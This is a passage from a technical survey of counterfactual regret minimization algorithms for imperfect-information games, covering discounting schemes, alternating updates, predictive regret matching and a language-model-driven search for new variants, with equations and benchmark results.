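dσ(I, a)/dt = σ(I, a) · r(I, a),

where r(I, a) is the counterfactual regret. Each information set therefore follows an ordinary replicator equation with counterfactual payoffs. Hedge inside CFR and the kernel method both have this limit as η goes to zero, because (1/η) ln Z then approaches the average payoff.

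Gatti and colleagues prove that the equation reaches every position with the same probability as the replicator dynamics on plans. The matrix-game results therefore still hold. Each player's regret is at most ln N from a uniform start over plans, so the gap of the average strategies falls like 1/T. If some equilibrium gives every action positive probability, the sum over both players of

Σ_I π\*(I)·KL(σ\*(I)‖σ(I))

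stays constant, and current play keeps circling. Kuhn poker has no such equilibrium, since calling with the Jack always loses, and the probabilities of actions that no equilibrium uses go to zero.

Gatti and colleagues claim the same equivalence for a discrete rule that multiplies each probability by its payoff divided by the average payoff. In their proof, they assume that a plan's weight is the product of its action probabilities, but this rule does not preserve that product form. Suppose chance picks one of two decisions with equal probability, and each decision has two actions, with payoffs of 1 and 3. Starting from uniform play, the update on plans and the update on the sequence form both give the better action probability 5/8 after one step. After two steps, the update on plans gives 0.722 and the update on the sequence form gives 0.729. The exponential update does preserve the product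 form, so the kernel method is exact.

### CFR as a whole-tree method

The regret matching versions of CFR are also whole-tree methods. For a single decision, Farina, Kroer and Sandholm had derived RM from follow-the-regularised-leader and RM+ from mirror descent. *Equivalence Analysis between Counterfactual Regret Minimization and Online Mirror Descent* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) extended the result to the full tree, with squared Euclidean length instead of entropy as the local regulariser.

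Suppose follow-the-regularised-leader maximises σ·L(I) − (β/2)‖σ‖² at an information set, where L(I, a) is the accumulated value of action a. The solution is

σ(a) = [L(I, a) − c]⁺/β,

where c makes the probabilities sum to one. Regret matching has the same form, with the payoff U(I) that the player has actually accumulated at I in place of c, and the sum of the positive regrets in place of β. Setting β to that sum forces c to equal U(I), so the two strategies agree at last decisions.

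Earlier decisions also depend on the value passed up the tree. CFR passes up U(I), whereas follow-the-regularised-leader passes up the maximum, which is larger by (β/2)‖σ‖². Liu and colleagues cancel the difference by adding (β/2)‖σₜ₊₁(I)‖² to the local regulariser. This term depends on the next strategy, which is already available when the parent needs it because the program works up the tree. The same construction, with β equal to the sum of the RM+ totals, turns mirror descent into CFR with RM+.

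Since β acts as the inverse of a learning rate, CFR has a separate learning rate at every information set and sets it from the regrets seen there. Hedge with one constant rate does not make this adjustment. The equivalence does not improve CFR's proved convergence rate, and setting β exactly would require running CFR as well.

Liu and colleagues therefore tested approximations that set β from the opponent's average probability of reaching each information set. Across eight benchmark games, their mirror descent variant always beat standard mirror descent and lost to CFR+ only in the two games with the most chance events. In Leduc poker, removing their weighting scheme slowed convergence considerably, while removing the term that depends on the next strategy had much less effect.

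## Weighting, discounting and alternating updates

CFR gives every round the same weight in the regret totals and the average strategy. The early rounds are usually the worst, because both players start with uniform strategies. Faster variants traverse the game tree the same way but give early rounds less weight, and most also update the players' strategies in turn.

### How one early mistake lingers

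In *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization*, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm consider a player who uses regret matching to choose among three actions with payoffs of 0, 1 and −1,000,000 in every round. Uniform play in round 1 has an average payoff of −333,333, so the regret totals become 333,333, 333,334 and −666,667. From round 2 the player avoids the third action but splits its probability almost evenly between the other two. Regret matching takes 471,407 rounds to settle on the action with payoff 1, and RM+ takes just as long.

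This number arises because each new regret vector is at a right angle to the vector of positive totals. The length of the vector of positive totals therefore stays close to its value after round 1, √2 · 333,333 ≈ 471,405. The better action's payoff is 1 higher, so its total gains exactly 1 per round on the other's. The worse action's total reaches zero when this lead equals the length of the vector, after about 471,405 rounds.

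Round 1 also makes the average strategy worse. After 1,000 equally weighted rounds, the average strategy still plays the terrible action with probability 1/3,000, for an expected loss of 333 per round. Weighting round t by t reduces this loss to 0.67, and weighting it by t² reduces it to 0.001.

### CFR+

Tammelin (2014), in *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+*, changed CFR in three ways:

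1. RM+ replaces regret matching at every information set, so negative totals go back to zero after each round.
2. Later rounds count for more in the average strategy. With linear averaging, the running sum for action a at information set I grows by t·πᵢ(I)·σₜ(I, a) in round t, instead of πᵢ(I)·σₜ(I, a).
3. The players update in turn, so the second player responds to the first player's new strategy.

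Tammelin's own weight for round t was max(t − d, 0), where d is the number of rounds skipped before averaging begins. In one-card poker with various deck sizes, CFR+ brought exploitability below one millibet per hand more than ten times faster than CFR. The version of CFR in this comparison also used alternating updates, so the gain came from RM+ and the averaging. Tammelin observed that the current strategy of CFR+ often came close to converging without averaging, and that the many zero totals compress well, which saves memory. The reset is easy to add to an existing solver. *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) does it with one extra statement.

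Linear averaging should be paired with RM+. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* warns that the proof for linear averaging in CFR+ does not cover plain CFR, and the earlier example shows why. Action A always pays 0, while action B pays −1 for 100 rounds and then +1 for 100. Regret matching plays A throughout, and B's payoffs sum to zero. If round t has weight t, B's weighted total is 15,050 − 5,050 = 10,000. Dividing by the sum of the weights, 20,100, gives the player a regret of about 0.5 per round. RM+ switches to B early enough that its weighted regret is negative.

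The proof for RM+ uses the fact that its totals cannot fall below zero. Each round's change in a total is therefore at least as large as that round's true regret, and the running sum of these changes is never negative. After T rounds, this sum is at most ρ√(|A|T), as with regret matching, so the sum weighted by t is largest if the whole increase comes in round T, which makes it at most T·ρ√(|A|T). Dividing by the sum of the weights, T(T + 1)/2, gives roughly twice the bound for equal weights. Brown and Sandholm extend the argument to any weights that never decrease. In their experiments, weights of t² worked better than t, although t² raises the bound from two to three times that of CFR.

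### Linear and discounted CFR

CFR+ discounts early rounds only in the average. Its regrets keep round 1 at full weight, so RM+ does no better than regret matching on the million-point mistake. Linear CFR, which Brown and Sandholm introduced, gives round t the weight t in the regrets as well. The better action's lead grows by t in round t, so its total growth over T rounds, T(T + 1)/2, reaches 471,405 after about 970 rounds, the number they report. Linear CFR does not need to reset negative totals, because the regrets and the average use the same weights. The general bound for regret matching with weights wₜ is ρ√|A| · √(Σ wₜ²)/Σ wₜ, which for wₜ = t is 2/√3 ≈ 1.15 times the bound for equal weights.

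Discounted CFR (DCFR) generalises both algorithms. It has three parameters, and *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) writes its regret update in this form, where rₜ is the counterfactual regret of round t:

Rₜ(I, a) = f · Rₜ₋₁(I, a) + rₜ(I, a),

f = (t − 1)^α / ((t − 1)^α + 1) if Rₜ₋₁(I, a) is positive, and (t − 1)^β / ((t − 1)^β + 1) otherwise.

The running sum for the average strategy becomes

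Sₜ(I, a) = ((t − 1)/t)^γ · Sₜ₋₁(I, a) + πᵢ(I)·σₜ(I, a).

The product of the factors ((t − 1)/t)^γ gives round t a weight proportional to t^γ. In the table, α = ∞ or β = ∞ means a factor of 1, and β = −∞ means a factor of 0.

| Algorithm | α (positive regrets) | β (negative regrets) | γ (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFR | ∞ | ∞ | 0 |
| CFR+ with linear averaging | ∞ | −∞ | 1 |
| Linear CFR | 1 | 1 | 1 |
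| DCFR, recommended | 3/2 | 0 | 2 |

α sets how quickly old positive regrets fade. At α = 1, round 1 loses all its weight in the long run. At α = 3/2 the discount factors approach 1 so fast that round 1 keeps about 11% of its weight forever. DCFR would therefore need about 52,000 rounds on the million-point example, far fewer than CFR+ but far more than Linear CFR.

β controls how long the player holds a grudge against an action. At β = 0, a negative total halves every round, so an action with a regret of −1 per round settles at −2 instead of sinking without limit, and a few good rounds are enough to bring it back. The price is that DCFR works less well with pruning, which relies on very negative totals. Brown and Sandholm suggest β = 1/2 for solvers that prune, because totals can then still fall without limit.

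These settings came from Brown and Sandholm's experiments on four subgames of heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, produced by the poker program Libratus, and a five-card version of Goofspiel, a bidding game. All runs used alternating updates. Linear CFR did best in the two subgames with a $500 pot and up to $20,000 at stake, where a bad call is extremely costly. It did poorly in Goofspiel, which has few severe mistakes, and fell behind CFR+ over very long runs. DCFR did at least as well as CFR+ in every game, tying with it in Goofspiel and usually beating it by a factor of 2 or 3 in the others.

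More discounting can hurt performance. Linear CFR with negative regrets reset to zero performed worse than both plain Linear CFR and CFR+, even though it has the same proved bound as plain Linear CFR. Setting β = −∞ in DCFR, which also resets negative regrets, usually worked equally well but sometimes caused a jump in exploitability that took many rounds to undo.

DCFR's guarantee has the same order as CFR's but a constant about six times larger. The proof uses the argument for CFR+, with −2ρ replacing zero as the lower limit on regret totals. The totals cannot fall below −2ρ because negative totals halve each round.

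### Learned and scheduled discounting

The fixed setting (α, β, γ) = (3/2, 0, 2) is a compromise across games and across the rounds of a run. Dynamic DCFR, by Xu and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning on four small games to train an agent that chooses each parameter during the run, from −5 to 5. According to Zhang, McAleer and Sandholm (2024), in *Faster Game Solving via Hyperparameter Schedules*, the training took 24 hours on 200 processor cores, and running the agent adds computation to every solve.

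Zhang and colleagues replaced the agent with three straight lines. For a run of n rounds, their algorithm HS-DCFR(30) uses in round t

α = 1 + 3t/n, β = −1 − 2t/n, γ = 30 − 5t/n.

HS-DCFR(15) starts γ at 15. Applying the γ schedules to predictive CFR+, a variant that chooses its strategy using a prediction of the next regrets, gives HS-PCFR+(30) and HS-PCFR+(15).

The large γ is the main change from earlier practice. The following table shows how much of each scheme's average comes from different parts of a run, and the leading constant of the proved bound on the gap.

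| Algorithm | Weight on the first half of the run | Weight on the last tenth | Bound relative to CFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFR | 50% | 10% | 1 |
| CFR+ with linear averaging | 25% | 19% | 2 |
| DCFR | 12.5% | 27% | 6 |
| HS-DCFR(30) | 0.0000005% | 94% | 83 |

The bound gets worse with each row of the table, but measured speed mostly improves. After 1,000 rounds on ten benchmark games, HS-DCFR(30)'s exploitability was on average 3.1 orders of magnitude lower than Dynamic DCFR's, and HS-PCFR+(30)'s was on average 12.5 orders of magnitude lower than that of the best of four earlier algorithms.

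Gains this large probably come from games where current play converges quickly. If current play approaches equilibrium exponentially fast, the first few rounds still leave an error in the average that falls only like 1/T^(γ+1), or about 10⁻⁹ for γ = 2 and T = 1,000. With γ near 30 this error is negligible, and the average is about as good as recent play. In a small battleship game and in liar's dice with four-sided dice, the exploitability of the HS-PCFR+ variants fell exponentially, with no plateau by round 1,000.

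In Leduc poker and a larger version of it, however, HS-DCFR(30) beat HS-PCFR+(30) by more than an order of magnitude. Zhang and colleagues recommend HS-DCFR(30) for large poker games, but acknowledge that in some games the advantage of the schedules shrinks as the game grows.

The schedules still need tuning. The user has to fix n in advance, and the best starting γ depends on the game. Among the values tried, it was 30 for Kuhn poker and 15 for four-card Goofspiel. It is also hard to explain why a constant γ of 30 did much worse than the schedule that falls from 30 to 25, and was the worst option tested in a limited-information version of Goofspiel. The averaging weights alone do not account for the difference, because by the formula the last tenth of the run gets 96% of the weight with the constant γ and 94% with the schedule.

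### A search by language model

Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, automated the search for such variants. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and the better versions survive to be rewritten again. The search space was the code of three Python classes:

- one that adds a round's regrets to the totals,
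- one that turns the totals into the next strategy,
- one that adds that strategy to the average.

The search space covers all the variants above, and the search started from CFR+. Li and colleagues scored each candidate by its exploitability after 1,000 rounds on four training games: three-player Kuhn poker, two-player Leduc poker, four-card Goofspiel and liar's dice with five-sided dice. They then tested the best candidate, unchanged, on 14 other games.

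The winner, VAD-CFR (volatility-adaptive discounted CFR), adjusts its discounts to a moving average of recent regret sizes. It increases positive regrets by 10% and keeps every regret total from falling below −20. It also acts on a prediction of the next regrets and leaves the first 500 rounds out of the average strategy. Compared with seven earlier algorithms, it ranked in the top three on all 18 games and had the lowest exploitability on 15.

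Li and colleagues removed parts of the algorithm one at a time to see which mattered. Their scores average the middle half of the games on a logarithmic scale. The table converts these scores into a typical ratio of the reduced algorithm's exploitability to the full algorithm's. A ratio above 1 means the change increased exploitability.

| Change to VAD-CFR | Training games | Test games |
|---|---|---|
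| No adjustment to recent regret sizes | 7 | 1.07 |
| No boost for positive regrets | 9 | 1.6 |
| No prediction, and plain regret matching | 11 million | 8 |
| Same discount for positive and negative regrets | 16,000 | 12 |
| No delay in averaging | 180,000 | 100 |
| Only the last three components kept (WOP-CFR) | 6 | 0.76 |

The adjustment and the boost helped mainly on the games that the search had optimised for. The simplified algorithm, WOP-CFR (warm-started optimistic predictive CFR), keeps only prediction, unequal discounts and delayed averaging, and does slightly better than VAD-CFR on unseen games. Its regret update is that of DCFR with α = 1.5 and β = −0.1, and its next strategy is

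σₜ₊₁(I, a) ∝ ( [f · Rₜ(I, a) + rₜ(I, a)/(1 + t/100)]⁺ )^1.5,

where f is the discount factor for the sign of Rₜ(I, a). From round 501 on, the average gives round t the weight t². WOP-CFR was in the top three on all 18 games and had the lowest exploitability on 14. Like regret matching, it is scale-invariant, whereas VAD-CFR contains constants in payoff units, such as the floor of −20.

The delay has the largest effect on unseen games, although without it the first 500 of 1,000 rounds would make up only 12.5% of the average under t² weights. Tammelin's original weights already included a delay d. But a delay of exactly half the run may partly result from the fixed horizon of 1,000 rounds, and a user who stops before round 501 has no average.

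Li and colleagues overstate how much the discount for negative regrets differs from DCFR's when they describe it as an almost instantaneous way of forgetting them. With β = −0.1, the factor is about 1/3 in round 1,000, compared with 1/2 for DCFR. The ablation replaced −0.1 with 1.5, so it shows that old negative regrets should fade quickly, but not that −0.1 is better than 0.

The study has other limitations, most of which Li and colleagues list. The results come from a single run of AlphaEvolve. The training and test games share three families, and the largest game has about 348,000 information sets. WOP-CFR has no convergence proof, and people chose which components to keep. The comparison also leaves out HS-DCFR(30), the schedule that Zhang and colleagues recommend for large poker games.

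### Why alternation breaks the usual proof

With alternating updates, player 1 computes xₜ₊₁ from the payoffs against yₜ, and player 2 then computes yₜ₊₁ from the payoffs against xₜ₊₁. The table shows RM+ in the game A = [[2, −1], [−1, 1]] under both orders. Each pair gives the probabilities of row 1 and column 1, which are both 0.4 at equilibrium.

| Round | Simultaneous | Alternating |
|---|---|---|
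| 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0.11, 0 | 0.11, 0.49 |
| 4 | 0, 0.85 | 0.25, 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.50, 1 | 0.47, 0.56 |

In round 3, the alternating column player has already begun to respond to the row player's move to row 2. After five rounds, the linearly weighted averages have a gap of 0.71 with simultaneous updates and 0.27 with alternating updates.

The equality that links regret to the gap fails for alternating updates, because the payoffs in the two regrets no longer cancel. Player 1's regret now uses the payoff of xₜ against yₜ, while player 2's uses the payoff of xₜ₊₁ against yₜ. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm pointed out that the original proof for CFR+ did not account for this. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (Burch, Moravcik and Schmid, 2018) reproduces their counterexample. Each player chooses 0 or 1, and player 1 wins 1 from player 2 only if both choose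 1. Suppose both players switch between 0 and 1 every round, always making the same choice.

- Player 1 meets yₜ = xₜ, wins whenever player 2 chooses 1, and could not have done better, so its regret is zero.
- Player 2 meets xₜ₊₁, which is always the opposite of yₜ, never loses anything, and also has zero regret.

Both averages are (0.5, 0.5), and their gap is 0.5 however long the run.

Burch and colleagues repair the proof by keeping the term that no longer cancels. With equal weights, let x̄ be the average of x₂ to x_{T+1} and ȳ the average of y₁ to y_T. Then

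Gap(x̄, ȳ) = (R₁ + R₂ − Δ)/T, where Δ = Σₜ (xₜ₊₁·Ayₜ − xₜ·Ayₜ).

Δ is the sum of player 1's gains from each update, measured against the opponent's strategy before the opponent updates. In the counterexample, player 1 gives up a win every second round, so Δ = −T/2, which accounts for the gap of 0.5. If an algorithm's updates never make a player worse off against the opponent's current strategy, then Δ ≥ 0 and the usual bound holds.

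Regret matching and RM+ both have this property. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?*, give a short proof for RM+. Let s be the sum of player 1's new totals qₜ₊₁, so that xₜ₊₁ = qₜ₊₁/s, and let dₜ be the regret vector of round t. Then

xₜ₊₁·Ayₜ − xₜ·Ayₜ = xₜ₊₁·dₜ = qₜ₊₁·dₜ/s = (qₜ₊₁ − qₜ)·dₜ/s.

The last step uses qₜ·dₜ = 0. A total rises only if its regret is positive and falls only if its regret is negative, so no term of the final product is negative.

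For game trees, Burch and colleagues work backwards from the last decisions. At a last decision, the new strategy earns at least as much as the old one against the same opponent. Every action leading there is therefore worth at least as much as before, so the same argument applies one decision earlier, and so on back to the start of the game. This restores the original bound for CFR+ with linear averaging, 2ρ|I|√(|A|/T), where |I| counts both players' information sets.

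The argument also covers DCFR, because discounting multiplies all positive totals at an information set by the same factor, which leaves the current strategy unchanged. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, state their bounds only for simultaneous updates, although all their experiments use alternating updates.

### Is alternation a form of optimism?

The repaired proof shows that alternation is safe, not that it is faster. A common explanation for its speed is that player 2 sees player 1's next strategy, which is what optimistic rules try to guess. Li and Huang tested this idea by comparing two versions of RM+ that give player 2 the same information in every round:

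- In the alternating version, player 2 adds its regret against xₜ₊₁ to its stored totals.
- In the predictive version, player 2 stores its regret against the old strategy xₜ. It adds the regret against xₜ₊₁ only to a temporary copy, uses the copy to choose yₜ₊₁, and then discards it.

Alternation did not behave like optimism with a perfect prediction on 47 matrix games. After 20,000 rounds, the predictive version's gap was typically 33 times larger than that of alternating updates. Simultaneous updates did only a little worse, with a gap 41 times larger.

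Li and Huang studied the difference on the games [[a, −1], [−1, 1]] with a between 1 and 4, which include the example A at a = 2. In the predictive version, player 2's stored totals stay close to zero, because a player who already plays the best column adds no regret for that column, while the other column's total only falls. The temporary signal alone then determines the next strategy, and since its two entries have opposite signs, player 2 jumps to a pure strategy however small the signal is. In the alternating version, the totals grow to between 37 and 60, so each new signal moves the strategy only slightly. Over the second half of a million rounds, the alternating version stayed within 0.04 of the equilibrium probabilities, while player 2 in the predictive version kept jumping between columns.

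Storing the signal therefore matters, but storing half of it is nearly enough. When Li and Huang moved 50% of the fresh signal into the stored totals, the typical gap was only 1.65 times that of full alternation. Outdated information does much more harm. If player 2 responds to a mixture of 99% new and 1% old information, the typical gap is already 2.6 times larger, which counts against the idea that alternation is merely a slightly fresher simultaneous update. The results also did not fit a third explanation, that alternation works by damping the players' movements, because even slight extra damping slowed it down.

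The remaining candidate was for both players to use ordinary optimism. The table shows the final gap divided by the gap with alternating RM+, so values below 1 mean faster convergence than with alternation.

| Game | Simultaneous RM+ | Player 2 predicts perfectly | Both players predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 matrix games (median) | 41 | 33 | 0.13 |
| Kuhn poker | 119 | 75 | 0.07 |
| Leduc poker | 321 | about 1,500 | 19 to 70 |
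| Liar's dice, 51,176 positions | 5.1 | 0.98 | 2.0 |
| Liar's dice, 294,877 positions | 3.1 | 1.09 | 1.6 |

The last column is for predictive RM+, except in Leduc poker, where it gives the range over three optimistic methods. Optimism by both players beat alternation on most matrix games and on Kuhn poker but did much worse on Leduc poker, so the two mechanisms differ. Alternation beat simultaneous updates in every row, though by much less in liar's dice than elsewhere. Li and Huang had predicted that the large differences in Leduc poker would carry over to liar's dice, and they report that this prediction failed. In liar's dice, the perfect predictor was about as fast as alternation, even though its strategies stayed far from those of the alternating run.

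On the matrix games, RM+ with both alternation and prediction typically had a gap about a third as large as with the better of the two alone.

These tests rule out only particular implementations of theories that involve prediction. For example, Li and Huang did not test predictions that persist in a separate memory. The update rule also matters. They cite the opposite result for fictitious play, by Lazarsfeld and colleagues, in which optimism alone keeps regret bounded in 2-by-2 games with a fully mixed equilibrium, while alternation alone can still leave regret of order √T.

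The theorem that separates the alternating and predictive versions assumes that player 2's strategy in the alternating run stays a fixed distance from both pure strategies. Li and Huang observed this at all 60 values of a that they tested, over 200,000 rounds, but have not proved that it lasts forever. Under this assumption, the two runs are at least a fixed distance apart each time the predictive version returns to a pure strategy. The theorem does not rule out that these returns eventually stop. In the tests they continued, in 33% to 95% of the later rounds, but there is no proof that they always do.

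The size of the speed-up is also unexplained. On the 47 matrix games, Li and Huang split the advantage of alternating over simultaneous updates into a part due to smaller regrets and a part due to Δ, using a logarithmic scale. Smaller regrets typically accounted for 60%, but no theorem guarantees that alternation reduces them. Between 20,000 and 200,000 rounds, the gap of alternating RM+ fell roughly like T^(−0.82), faster than the proved 1/√T. It is not known whether alternating RM+ has a worst-case rate of 1/T, as some alternating gradient methods do.

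## Predictive regret matching and its instability

Optimistic multiplicative weights uses the last payoffs as a prediction of the next ones, which improves the convergence rate of its average strategy from 1/√T to 1/T. Predictive RM+ (PRM+) applies the same prediction to regret matching. Inside CFR it is one of the fastest solvers in practice, but nobody has proved that it converges faster than RM+, and on one 3-by-3 game it converges just as slowly. The problem is that its effective step size can grow during a run. Several modified versions now have the 1/T guarantee, and some of them are as fast as PRM+ on benchmark games.

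### The rule and its regret bound

Farina and colleagues (2020) derived RM+ from mirror descent, and they obtained PRM+ by putting the predictive version of mirror descent into the same derivation. Let q be the RM+ totals. In round t the player does four things:

1. It adds a guess vₜ of the next regret vector to the totals and sets negative entries to zero, which gives a temporary vector θₜ = [qₜ₋₁ + vₜ]⁺.
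2. It plays each action in proportion to its entry in θₜ.
3. It receives the payoffs gₜ and computes the true regret vector dₜ, with entries gₜ(i) − xₜ·gₜ.
4. It discards θₜ and updates the stored totals to qₜ = [qₜ₋₁ + dₜ]⁺.

The prediction vₜ is usually the last regret vector, dₜ₋₁. Setting vₜ = 0 gives RM+. In the game A = [[2, −1], [−1, 1]], the row player's regret totals after two rounds are (0.25, 2) under both rules, and the last regret vector is (0, 2). RM+ next plays row 1 with probability 0.25/2.25 = 0.11. PRM+ counts the last vector twice, so it plays row 1 with probability 0.25/4.25 = 0.06.

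Farina and colleagues prove that the regret depends only on the errors of the guesses:

R ≤ √2 · √(Σₜ ‖dₜ − vₜ‖²).

The right-angle argument for regret matching leads to the same place. The new regret vector dₜ is now at right angles to θₜ, the vector the player acted on, and no longer to the stored totals. As long as no entry falls below zero, θₜ = qₜ₋₁ + vₜ, and expanding the square gives

‖qₜ‖² = ‖qₜ₋₁‖² + ‖dₜ − vₜ‖² − ‖vₜ‖².

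Dropping the last term and summing over the rounds shows that ‖q_T‖, and therefore the regret, is at most √(Σₜ ‖dₜ − vₜ‖²). This bound also holds when entries reach zero.

Guessing dₜ is harder than guessing the payoffs, because dₜ also depends on the player's own next strategy through xₜ·gₜ. Even if the payoffs repeat, a change of strategy shifts every entry of dₜ by the same amount. This shift doesn't affect multiplicative weights, but in regret matching it changes the proportions between the totals.

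### Results on benchmark games

Farina and colleagues ran PRM+ at every information set, using alternating updates and weighting round t by t² in the average strategy. They called the algorithm PCFR+ and compared it with CFR+, DCFR and Linear CFR on 18 zero-sum games. The prediction adds one clipping step per information set, so an iteration takes almost the same amount of computation in all four algorithms.

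| Game | Result for PCFR+ |
|---|---|
| Battleship and pursuit-evasion | Gap smaller by 3 to 6 orders of magnitude after 500 iterations, and by about 10 after 2,000 |
| Goofspiel | Gap smaller by 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude |
| Kuhn poker | Fastest of the four |
| Liar's dice | Level with DCFR |
| Leduc poker | Slightly faster than CFR+, slower than DCFR |
| Final betting round of a hand that Libratus played | About as fast as CFR+, slower than DCFR |

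Averaging with weights t² does not explain PCFR+'s gains over CFR+ outside poker. When Farina and colleagues gave CFR+ the same weights, its convergence slowed on every game except poker and liar's dice. On Leduc poker and the Libratus hand, it sped up enough to slightly outperform PCFR+.

PCFR+ converged faster in games where its predictions were more accurate. The average prediction error fell very quickly in battleship and pursuit-evasion, reached about 10⁻⁵ in Goofspiel, and was still about 10⁻³ in the Libratus hand. Fast convergence could also be the cause of the accurate predictions, because strategies barely change as a run converges, which makes them easy to predict.

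PCFR+ has since become a standard solver. Nguyen and colleagues note that Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, uses the alternating version of PCFR+ to compute equilibria. In this variant of chess, players see only part of the board.

### A 3-by-3 game with slow convergence

Farina and colleagues left open whether PRM+ converges at rate 1/T, as optimistic mirror descent does, or whether its less stable updates prevent that. Good predictions can cause instability by shrinking the totals. The squared length of the totals, ‖qₜ‖², changes by ‖dₜ − vₜ‖² − ‖vₜ‖², so it falls whenever the prediction error is smaller than the prediction.

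Suppose a player's two actions both have a total of 1. In the last round the player mixed evenly and the payoffs were 1 and 0, so the last regret vector is (0.5, −0.5). PRM+ plays in proportion to (1.5, 0.5), which means 75% on the first action. If the payoffs repeat, the new regret vector is (0.25, −0.75) and the totals become (1.25, 0.25). The length of the vector of totals falls from 1.41 to 1.27, which cannot happen under RM+.

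Smaller cumulative regrets mean a larger effective step size. If they get close to zero, an ordinary payoff difference can swing the strategy from one extreme to the other.

The jumps do little harm to the player who makes them. Farina, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2023), in *Regret Matching+*, show that a player's strategy can move far in one round only if its totals are small, and small totals mean low regret. The cost falls on the opponent, who has to learn against a strategy that it cannot predict. They found this in the following game:

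| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 3 | −4 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The game's only equilibrium is (1/12, 1/12, 5/6) for the row player and (1/3, 5/12, 1/4) for the column player, with a value of 1/4. Under PRM+ with simultaneous updates, the row player's strategy cycles rapidly between distant points, while the column player's changes by only about 10⁻⁵ per round. The row player's regret stays near zero and the column player's grows almost like √T, so the gap of the plain average falls like 1/√T.

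Linear averaging did not help. Convergence slowed after about 10,000 rounds, and over the last million rounds the gap fell like T^(−0.496) for PRM+ and T^(−0.497) for alternating RM+. RM+ is slow for a different reason. Both players' strategies change smoothly in that run, but without predictions one of them still builds up large regret. The slowest rate previously measured for RM+ was T^(−0.74), and nobody had found a hard game for PRM+.

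RM+ can also jump when payoffs are chosen adversarially. Suppose action 2 always pays 0 and action 1 pays −2, 1, −2, 2, −4, 4, −8, 8 and so on. RM+ then alternates forever between an even split and pure action 2, because the payoffs grow as fast as the regret totals. A small step size prevents this in mirror descent by limiting how far the strategy moves in one round.

The current strategies can also fail to converge on the 3-by-3 game. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret Matching Algorithms in Games*, ran four rules on it for 100,000 rounds. The gap of the current strategies stayed around 0.1 for RM+, alternating RM+ and PRM+, so even the best iterates of these three rules were poor. Alternating PRM+ converged quickly. This is numerical evidence from one game, but that game has a unique equilibrium, which is normally the easy case. Cai and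 colleagues' only positive theorem for plain RM+ requires a strict equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the only best response to the other's. Such an equilibrium is pure, and most games of interest have none.

### Keeping the totals away from zero

Farina, Grand-Clément and colleagues tried three repairs, all of which add a step size η that the user has to choose.

Stable PRM+ starts every total at a positive number R₀ and restarts from there whenever all totals have fallen to R₀ or below. Restarting does no harm, because at that moment no action has positive regret since the last start. If all players use the rule with η tuned to the horizon, each player's regret grows only like T^(1/4). However, the players restart at different times, which prevented a proof that the sum of their regrets stays bounded.

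Smooth PRM+ instead keeps the regret totals away from zero. Whenever their sum would drop below 1, it moves them to the nearest point where the sum is 1. The strategy then changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the totals. The sum of the two players' regrets stays bounded, so the unweighted average of the strategies converges at rate 1/T.

Extragradient RM+ uses the same restricted region and computes the payoffs twice per round. It takes a trial step, computes the payoffs there, and then uses them to take the real step from the original point. It also has the 1/T rate, but it does not guarantee low regret against an arbitrary opponent.

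Cai and colleagues proved that the last iterates of smooth PRM+ and extragradient RM+ also converge to an equilibrium, and that the best iterate's gap falls as 1/√T. If the program restarts each time the distance between consecutive iterates has halved, the last iterate converges at a linear rate. Because the last iterate converges, the program does not need to store the average strategy alongside the current one.

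On the 3-by-3 game, all three repairs beat RM+ and PRM+ by a wide margin, and their duality gap fell roughly like 1/T² under linear averaging. But on 30 random games with 30 rows and 40 columns, the stable and smooth versions only matched PRM+, though they beat RM+. The extragradient version was more sensitive to η and sometimes did no better than RM+. These runs used η between 0.1 and 10, far outside the range the proofs cover. For smooth PRM+ in a two-player game with n actions each and payoffs between −1 and 1, the theorem uses η = 1/(2√2·n^1.5), which is about 0.001 for 40 actions and 0.00001 for a thousand.

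Step sizes are harder to tune in game trees. Farina, Grand-Clément and colleagues extended a related rule to CFR and found the provably safe step size "prohibitively small" on games with tens of thousands of sequence-form entries, while the algorithm often failed to converge with large constant step sizes. They instead used a simplified version without the guarantee, with the best of three step sizes, and it beat predictive CFR on some of the four games tested. In their work on scale-invariant regret matching, Zhang and colleagues conclude that smoothness undermines practical performance, and they suspect that regret matching is fast partly because it takes aggressive steps.

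### A length that never shrinks

Zhang and colleagues kept the aggressive steps and changed only the way the prediction enters. Their rule, IREG-PRM+ (increasing-regret extragradient PRM+), has no step size. Each round has four steps:

1. The player computes predicted payoffs m, which are what its actions would earn against the strategy that the opponent's stored totals imply.
2. It adds m to its own totals and subtracts a number γ from every entry. It chooses γ so that the positive part of the result is exactly as long as the old totals.
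3. It plays in proportion to this positive part.
4. It receives the true payoffs g, adds the surprise (g − m) minus its average under the player's strategy, and sets negative entries to zero.

In the earlier example, the totals are (1, 1) and the predicted payoffs are (1, 0). The right γ is 0.634, which gives a shifted vector of (1.37, 0.37), and the player puts 79% on the first action. If the prediction is correct, the surprise is zero and the totals become (1.37, 0.37). Their length is still 1.41, whereas under PRM+ it dropped to 1.27.

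The shift in step 2 gives the same result as feeding m to ordinary RM+ in a great many small pieces. Each piece moves the totals at right angles to their current direction, so in the limit they turn without changing length. The surprise in step 4 is also at right angles to the vector that the player acted on, so it can only lengthen the totals. Finding γ takes time linear in the number of actions.

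The slices also produce the movement credit on which the 1/T proofs rely. While RM+ absorbs the slices, its strategy moves gradually from x̃ₜ, the strategy that the stored totals imply, to xₜ. The real player used xₜ against all of m and so earned more than the gradual version. The totals therefore overstate the regret, and Zhang and colleagues bound the excess from below. For a player with n actions whose totals start at zero,

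R ≤ √(Σₜ ‖eₜ‖²) − (1/2n) Σₜ ρₜ‖xₜ − x̃ₜ‖²,

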